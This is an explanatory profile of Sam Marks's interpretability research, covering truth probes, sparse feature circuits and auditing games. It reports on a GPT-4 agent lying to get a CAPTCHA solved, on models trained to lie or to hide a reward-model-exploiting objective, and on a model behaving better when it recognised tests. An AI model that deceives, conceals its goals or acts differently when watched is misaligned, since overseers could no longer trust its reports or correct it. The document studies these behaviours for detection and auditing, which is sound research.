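# Sam Marks: interpretability, auditing for hidden objectives, and public views

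## Looking for truth inside language models (2022–2023)

Sam Marks is an AI safety researcher who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. In the summer of 2022 Marks was a fellow of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentored AI safety research programme. Marks was later a postdoc under David Bau, working on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal computation. The team Marks now leads tries to judge AI systems by whether the processes behind their behaviour look suspicious, not by the behaviour alone. One problem it works on, according to MATS's profile *Samuel Marks*, is detecting when a language model is lying, including when this is hard to tell from its inputs and outputs. Marks took up an early form of that problem in a 2023 paper with Max Tegmark of MIT.

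### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts which token comes next. It has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper and three give a point in a room. The same geometry applies to several thousand numbers, although nobody can picture the space. Moving in one direction through it changes all the numbers together in a fixed proportion. When a direction stands for something a human can name, such as whether a text is about basketball, researchers call it a feature.

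A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher records the activations for many statements labelled true or false and uses them to fit a weight for each activation value. The probe classifies a statement as true if the weighted sum of its activations is above a threshold. The weights form a direction, so a successful probe is some evidence that the model has a "truth direction". It is weak evidence by itself, because a probe can also score well by detecting anything that correlates with truth in its training data.

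Such a probe would be useful because a model can output a falsehood either because it lacks the right information or because it has the information and outputs something else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions a case documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a human with poor eyesight. The lie was evident from the agent's scratchpad, where it had first written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Without such a record, someone who does not already know the right answer cannot spot the falsehood by reading the output. The aim is a method for determining whether a model "believes" a given statement, only in the sense that its internal state marks the statement as true.

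### The word "not"

Several groups had already trained truth probes by 2023. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labelled statements, as did Kenneth Li and colleagues. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. Then B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not", and that the probes of Burns and colleagues had similar trouble. If a probe can judge "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France", it has probably found something other than truth.

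Marks and Tegmark partly blamed the data. Earlier work had used statements that were complicated, confusing or deliberately misleading, so they wrote their own. Each dataset has one template and one topic, and the statements are simple enough that the models almost certainly get them right, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negate the city and translation statements with "not", replace "larger" with "smaller", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Because China has many large cities, Marks and Tegmark drew the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would usually have been true.

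The most obvious alternative explanation was that the truth probes detected probable text, since language models are trained to predict likely text and true sentences are often likely. For the plain city statements, truth and the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text correlate at .85. For the negated city statements the correlation is −.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset called "likely", whose texts state no facts and end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, so a probe trained on it learns only to recognise probable text. These probes did well on the translation statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than probability.

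### Where the information sits

The experiments used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which activations to study. Patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved all the activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single activation with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

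Three groups of activations moved it. One sat over the city's name and probably encoded the city itself. Another sat at the very end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third lay over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model stores its assessment of the whole statement there. In the 13-billion-parameter model they took the activation at layer 15 over the full stop. (The largest model was less regular, and showed this pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations.)

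True and false statements from a single dataset form visibly separate clusters when plotted along the two axes of greatest variation, but the direction separating them can differ between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions, so a probe for one would reverse true and false on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separate along a shared direction. A similar change occurs across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where statements about cities and their negations separate along opposite directions at first, then at right angles, and finally along a shared direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association" (Beijing goes with China, whether or not the sentence says "not") and that a more abstract feature dominates in later layers.

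That suggested fixing the trouble with negation by training the probe on statements together with their opposites, so that a feature like close association cancels out. This worked, and it worked better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

### Mass-mean probing

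The standard way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the training labels. Marks and Tegmark noticed that this can produce the wrong direction even from good data. A model may represent truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then adds noise along the truth direction, and logistic regression tilts the probe away from that direction to cancel the noise. When a flat boundary can perfectly separate true and false statements, logistic regression converges on the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

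Their alternative needs no fitting. Take the mean of the true activations, μ⁺, and the mean of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mass-mean probe is then p(x) = σ(θᵀx), where x is a new activation measured from the centre of the data, θᵀx is the weighted sum, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A two-dimensional example with four points shows the difference. Truth runs along the horizontal axis, at +1 or −1, and an unrelated feature runs along the diagonal (1,1), at +2 or −2. The true statements then lie at (3,2) and (−1,−2), and the false ones at (1,2) and (−3,−2). The mean of the true points is (1,0) and the mean of the false points is (−1,0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2,0), which is the truth direction. The maximum-margin classifier finds (1,−1) instead. It separates the points perfectly, since the first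 coordinate minus the second equals 1 for both true points and −1 for both false ones, but a step along (1,−1) changes the unrelated feature as well as truth.

The right direction turns out to be a poor classifier of these four points. The true point (−1,−2) lies to the left of zero and the false point (1,2) to the right, so the simple mass-mean probe gets both wrong. For new data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark therefore add a correction:

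p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the points after subtracting each group's own mean. It describes how the coordinates vary together for reasons other than truth, and multiplying by its inverse discounts that variation. In the example every entry of Σ is 4, so it has no inverse. Adding a tiny amount ε to its diagonal makes it invertible, and Σ⁻¹θ then points along (4+ε, −4), which is practically (1,−1) again. Marks and Tegmark prove that for two bell-shaped clouds of points with the same covariance, the corrected probe and logistic regression find the same direction, given unlimited data. The formula is the linear discriminant analysis that R. A. Fisher published in 1936. Mass-mean probing adds a separate record of θ, the candidate for the feature itself, alongside the boundary that best sorts the training data.

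### Making the model change its answer

A probe may read a direction that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test this, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along each probe's direction, θ, and measured the effect on the output. The prompt contained two Spanish translations labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by a new translation for the model to label. For false statements, they added θ to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that it would raise the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. For true statements, they subtracted the same amount.

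They report the outcome as a normalised indirect effect. Let PD be the probability the model gives to TRUE minus the probability it gives to FALSE, averaged over many statements. For the change from false to true the effect is

(PD of false statements after the shift − PD of false statements) ÷ (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

An effect of zero means the shift did nothing, and an effect of one means the model labels the shifted false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements. For example, if true statements average +0.8 and false ones −0.6, and the shift raises the false ones to +0.59, the effect is 1.19 ÷ 1.4, or 0.85.

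These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, always tested on Spanish translations:

| Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | .31 | .73 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 |
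| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 |
| "Likely" text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 |

The probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the large gap between .85 and .33 on cities and negations. Mass-mean's advantage shrinks in the 70-billion-parameter model, where it scores .81 and .95 and logistic regression scores .61 and 1.00.

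A mass-mean direction computed from the "likely" data, which is probable and improbable text with no facts involved, changes the model's answers more than the direction computed from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline and point to the Spanish test set, where truth and probability correlate at .95. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the intervention experiments cannot distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction, so the evidence for truth over probability comes from the classification results.

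Marks and Tegmark acknowledge other limits. Because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial, the experiments cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The experiments also cover only one family of models. The paper explicitly excludes deception, question answering and instruction following, so it does not offer a lie detector.

### Why probes generalise, and why they fail

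Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested in an online discussion that models often represent the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of the two features is present. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but in January 2024 he reported in a post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024), that Shah was right. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the city statements and their negations, and found that a linear probe could tell, almost without error, whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true. The result was puzzling because a model has no obvious use for this information.

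If models do this generally, probes should generalize poorly. When a truth probe is trained on statements without "not", the features "true" and "true XOR contains not" fit the labels equally well, so the probe learns a mixture of the two. On negated statements the XOR feature reverses, and if both features vary equally strongly, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Real probes often do better than that. Marks's truth probe transferred easily from Alice's statements to Bob's, though much less well from plain statements to negated ones. This seems to be partly because the XOR directions vary less than the basic ones and so affect the probe less. Shah thought this was unsurprising, since a model gains little from XORs and would devote little capacity to them. Marks replied that these particular XORs looked completely useless, and he remained confused.

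Later studies have described the negation problem more precisely. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with a separate direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain statements classify such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but get almost all negated statements wrong between layers 4 and 10. The problem disappears in the middle layers, which matches the rotation Marks and Tegmark had seen in their plots. Researchers still disagree about how general the direction is. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. This would explain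 an earlier finding it cites, that probes trained on a single dataset lose about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 datasets largely eliminates the loss.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest an answer to a question the work above leaves open, that of why a text predictor would have a truth direction at all. They propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that registers one claim as false can better predict the next. In a corpus of news articles, they found pairs of certainly false event mentions in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts. They tested the idea in a one-layer model whose training texts each contained two facts, either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the facts, and after longer training it began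 comparing each stated fact with the memorised one. When the two match, they partly cancel, which makes the activation smaller. The normalisation step that follows turns this smaller size into a more confident prediction and a linear separation between true and false. "True" in this model means "frequent in the training data", so the mechanism doesn't resolve the ambiguity that Marks and Tegmark had conceded, between what is true and what people commonly say.

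### From truth to lies, and the prompting baseline

Marks and Tegmark compared their probes with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees some labelled examples and then labels a new statement itself. They varied the number of examples, picked the best prompts, and set the threshold so that half the statements were labelled true. Even so, they called few-shot prompting a "surprisingly weak baseline" and moved the figures to an appendix. In July 2025 Marks took nearly the opposite view of the field, saying that asking the model with a well-tuned prompt "would have been a very strong baseline" in all the work on classifying true and false statements that Marks knew of, and that researchers would do better to look for cases where it fails. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, though better models may account for some of the difference, since LLaMA-2 was weak by the standards of 2025.

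The tests that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025 support the later view. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes them as a trial of honesty and lie-detection techniques on a varied set of dishonest model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that asking a model in a separate conversation whether its statement was a lie gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest statement; 0.5 is guessing.) Training on general honesty data raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Marks has since said that such training helps only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied, so training it on questions like whether elephants are larger than mice does nothing.

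A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that existing model organisms often don't meet this condition, so both the good and the bad results of earlier lie detectors are hard to interpret. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. Smith and Chughtai (2025) note that many of the difficulties in evaluating deception detectors apply equally to follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?"

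Marks's next study of the subject used models censored by their developers rather than models trained to lie for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly anyway, which shows that they have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which Marks co-authored, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about such topics. Prompting a censored model to classify its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false material reached similar accuracy with less compute, which is probably the best practical argument for them at present.

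More elaborate detectors have not clearly done better. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat prompting, and larger models with only a prompt often beat them. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) again uses directions in activation space, now for what a model knows and for the persona it adopts. One persona direction flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether or not the model knew the answer. Combining a knowledge direction with a persona direction ranked lies better than a trained probe on all four models in the benchmark, though on Qwen both methods were close to guessing.

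## Sparse feature circuits and the case for useful interpretability (2024–2025)

A researcher who trains a linear probe has to decide in advance what to look for and needs labelled examples of it. Marks's next project, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), tried to explain how a language model produces a given behaviour without guessing the explanation first or relying on such examples. The experiments used Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters.

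### Splitting an activation into features

The obvious parts to study are neurons, the individual numbers in a model's activations. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the neurons behind a behaviour explains little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, b is a fixed offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, but nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any one activation. Training achieves this by penalising both the reconstruction error and the total size of the fᵢ. The features have no labels during training, so a person later works out what each one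 stands for from the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on three parts of every layer: the attention output, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) output and the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, the MLP processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which both add their outputs. The SAEs' reconstruction errors made up 1–15% of the variation in the activations. The method keeps each error term as a separate unit, so researchers can see how much of a behaviour the features don't explain.

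### From features to a circuit

After "The teacher" a model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when researchers patch that one feature, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto, from its value on "The teacher" to its value on "The teachers". A separate run for every feature would take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect instead:

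indirect effect ≈ gradient of m × (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher")

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as the feature grows. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has the value 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate assumes a constant gradient, which makes it too low in the earliest layers. To correct for this, the experiments averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values.

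The circuit's nodes are the features and error terms whose estimated effect is above a chosen threshold. The researchers select the connections between them using a similar calculation with its own threshold. When they have no contrasting pair of sentences, they estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero.

To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

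faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] ÷ [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

"Nothing" here means the model with every node set to its average value. On four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that the two counts are not fully comparable, because one error node combines everything the SAE missed at that point. Performance fell severely when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, and less when they removed the other error nodes.

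They also examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number there. This account of the grammar is plausible, but they kept the circuit to 86 nodes so that people could label them all, and its faithfulness was only .21.

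In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) exposed a more serious problem with the comparison with neurons. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and then compresses the result. Earlier work, including Marks's, had counted the numbers in the compressed output as neurons, although nothing in the architecture encourages them to be individually meaningful. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the longer list instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller on the same grammar test. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which is about as compact as the SAE circuits. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia, so their result does not correct the figure of 1,500 neurons for Pythia, but that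 figure probably reflects a poor choice of neurons as much as any advantage of SAEs.

SAE features may still be easier to interpret than neurons. Crowdworkers rated them as more interpretable in the 2024 paper, though the comparison again used the less promising kind of neuron. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Among 257 influential neurons, they found recognisable groups for "Texas" and "say a capital", but they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

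### SHIFT: editing a classifier by hand

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to fix something. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), is for classifiers that have learned to rely on the wrong signal. It has four steps:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
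3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was male and every nurse female, so it mostly learned gender. The circuit had 67 features, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among these four groups.

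| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

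A classifier that ignores gender should have a gender accuracy near 50%. After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Concept bottleneck probing, the rival method, lets the classifier see only how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts. Choosing features by human judgement also worked at least as well as removing the 55 features most responsible for gender accuracy, which can't be identified without the balanced labels.

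In the paper's last experiment, Marks and colleagues grouped texts automatically instead of choosing behaviours by hand, then computed circuits for thousands of groups. Some circuits were informative, showing for example that the model continues numbered sequences partly with a general feature for "the next number" and partly with features that copy from patterns such as "A3 … A". But in an April 2024 post, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks called the resulting catalogue "pretty slapdash" because some of the behaviours did not seem real and there was no good way to measure the quality of the results.

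### Validation by application

Marks developed the reasoning behind SHIFT into advice for the whole field in an August 2024 talk and a March 2025 post. Interpretability findings can be illusory, as happened with saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. The maps looked convincing, with a bird's beak and eye lit up, until Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network with random weights produced equally convincing ones. The method was apparently doing little more than detecting edges. Findings can also be true but unimportant. Marks compares interpretability to neuroscience, which has surely learned real things about the brain but, as far as Marks knows, has produced no truth serum better than alcohol.

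Researchers have standard checks for illusions, but they tend to make new kinds of claim before the right checks exist. Marks therefore proposed that more researchers, though not all, should use their findings to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy one. The goal must not refer to interpretability, so "make this model more honest" qualifies but "find the circuit for this behaviour" does not. The method must also win a "fair fight" against the best non-interpretability methods given the same data and access. For example, someone who claims to make a model more honest by editing its activations should compare this with telling the model to be honest and with fine-tuning it on the same honesty data.

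SHIFT was Marks's own example, and Marks described its limits. The comparison was fair only if nobody could collect new data. Otherwise, anyone could generate biographies of male nurses and train on them, which would work better than SHIFT.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later showed that SHIFT had not clearly won even under the rule. It reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, then training a probe on an early layer, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. On the layer used in the original experiment, accuracy was 86.5%. Much of SHIFT's effect came from features that respond to single words. Removing only the 10 features located right after the model reads in each token gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

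Marks accepted the criticism. Word deletion and SHIFT might both fail on harder tasks, and Marks said the worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion" would remain until someone found a task that distinguishes the two methods. Marks claimed that SHIFT has the advantage of being able to reveal a misleading signal nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about gender before deleting gendered words. Yet in another discussion Marks was unsure that interpretability is useful for discovering such signals, and thought the impressive part was removing a known one without labelled data that isolates it. Word deletion can also remove a known signal without such data, at least for gender in biographies.

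Harder tests have not resolved the question. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes one based on removing misleading correlations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin checked how much the benchmark's scores vary between repeated runs, whether they track the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. The correlation-removal test failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using it to evaluate SAEs.

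One commercial use of SAEs looked promising for a while. A company wanted a language model to write software tests without regular expressions (patterns for matching text), and Tilde Research used SAE features to detect and suppress them. In a thread preserved in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks said that, if true, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that researchers had not invented. Buck Shlegeris asked why the company could not just detect regular expressions in the output and reject those lines. Marks thought the company might have to reject whole blocks of code, but agreed that someone should test the simpler method.

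### Where behaviour is not enough

If ordinary methods keep outperforming interpretability, it needs problems that they cannot solve. Marks's April 2024 post defines one. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D, meaning that C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in D, but only one gets its answers in the intended way. The task is to identify that one using only inputs from D, by examining how the classifiers compute their answers. In the biography experiment, D contains only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a gender classifier and a profession classifier agree on all of them.

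The versions that matter for safety are harder. One classifier might judge whether a statement is true and another whether intelligent people would believe it, and the two would agree on everything people can check. Marks expected SHIFT to fail here. People interpret an SAE feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, so a feature for "true" and one for "true according to smart humans" would be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. Marks was more hopeful about measurement tampering, where one classifier might track whether a vault's contents are safe and another whether the security cameras show them as safe. The second classifier must always depend on information about the cameras, which should be much easier to recognise.

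A commenter questioned whether even the biography experiment met the rules, since researchers had trained and interpreted the SAEs on general text, which surely includes male nurses. Marks replied that the features would have been about as easy to interpret without that text. A feature that activates on female pronouns could in principle do so only when they refer to nurses, but nobody would take that possibility seriously. This argument is convincing for pronouns, though Marks allowed that subtler behaviours in larger models might be more of a problem.

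In July 2025 Marks turned this into a general rule for choosing problems. Standard machine learning is very good at producing a well-behaved model from data and behavioural oversight, which judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. As Marks put it, "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks are easy to produce and detect, so interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary training on them. Marks also did not count probes used purely as classifiers as interpretability, because they require no human understanding of the model's computation.

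Interpretability has better prospects where something prevents the standard approach from working:

- **The overseer does not know enough.** A model may write code that games its tests in ways too subtle for reviewers to catch, know that it is doing so, and not admit it. Or its written reasoning may be in a code that people cannot read.
- **The right data is unavailable.** If all the chest X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing the data could mean moving sick patients. A model that only pretends to be aligned could wait for evidence of a real opportunity that no test can fake.

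In such cases, Marks proposed cognitive oversight, which judges a model by whether it performs the desired computation. In practice, overseers would check only that the model's reasons are not egregiously wrong. Marks did not value understanding for its own sake here, arguing that most people would choose an AI doctor that is 99% accurate over one that is 95% accurate and fully interpretable. For work outside research, Marks advised trying to get better data first.

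One result from Marks's collaborators fits the rule fairly well. Models trained to write insecure code often become broadly misaligned. The researchers used an interpretability technique, without changing the training data, to produce models that learned to write insecure code but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the usual way.

The rule's usefulness depends on how often good data cannot be obtained. Marks said that most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing cognition without data that isolates it. A commenter doubted that such data would be missing in practice if people put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability. The doubt seems justified for X-rays or biographies, since money would usually buy the data. It is weaker for a model that would misbehave only when given an opportunity nobody can simulate, but no one has yet tested the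 methods on a naturally occurring model of that kind.

The findings could also be hard to act on. According to Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, evidence from a model's internals will persuade others only if it rests at least partly on behaviour, for instance if the suspicious reasoning also predicts what the model does. But in Marks's hardest case, there is no difference in behaviour.

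### The negative results for SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also tried to find a practical use for SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE features would ignore irrelevant details and so generalise better than an ordinary linear probe. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though SAEs had helped them find formatting quirks in their data.

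Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better probes, because the experiment actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. In Marks's view, there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and a fairer test would have people use their understanding to choose which features to keep or remove, as in SHIFT. Still, Marks thought that when a simple method without interpretability beats SAEs, people should usually think less of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs.

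Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failures combined, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that supports Nanda. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they note that the positive results, including SHIFT's, each come from a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. They found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting misleading correlations. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

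The disagreement comes partly from different hopes for SAEs. Many researchers had wanted a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, and Marks agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had expected only a kind of clustering loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, reasoning that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. Marks attributed only about 35% of the field's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, where Google DeepMind's researchers saw the most promise for SAEs.

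### Choosing the measure of success

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later adopted much the same standard as Marks. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected on future ones, and starts with the simplest method that might work. The paper's main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The case fits Marks's rule well because convincing test data is hard to make. It is less encouraging for SAEs, which did not beat a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

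However, a proxy task can mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. Researchers therefore need to keep asking how a proxy task differs from the real problem.

Critics of the pragmatic approach also object that interpretability is resource-intensive, and that if it must beat less demanding methods on a metric at every stage, work will survive for improving the metric rather than for teaching researchers the most about models. Marks accepts toy problems and asks only some researchers to take part, so this objection applies less to his proposal. But the proposal does depend on real understanding proving useful in applications reasonably soon. Others still pursue full understanding and test it directly. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a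 set of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, and even models this small are challenging to explain.

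## Auditing models for hidden objectives (2025–2026)

In the biography experiment, Marks and colleagues knew that the classifier relied on gender before they looked for the features responsible. A company preparing to release a model doesn't know what is wrong with it, if anything. It can run an alignment audit, in which auditors check the model for concerning goals, behaviours or tendencies. But if the auditors find nothing, they may have missed a problem. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed testing audits with auditing games. One team trains a model organism, which is a model with a known flaw, and auditors who haven't been told what the flaw is try to find it.

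### The model that exploits its graders

The first game used a model with a hidden objective, a goal that it pursues but does not disclose when asked. Developers often train assistants with reward models, which automatically score answers as a stand-in for human judgement but make systematic errors. The model in the game does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it, and denies doing so. Users see only odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid.

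*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the training of a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford University study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as the one involving chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal why.

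To win, auditors had to find the goal behind the habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams did. Interpretability helped to rule out the possibility that the habits were unrelated by showing that, when the model exhibits them, its computation involves the concept of reward-model biases, and that this concept affects the output. Cognitive oversight depends on this sort of evidence. Marks has acknowledged, however, that the work did not show interpretability to be the most effective way to win, and that some behavioural techniques also did well. One technique from the project has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

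*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a post by Marks from August 2025, lists what makes the model a good test:

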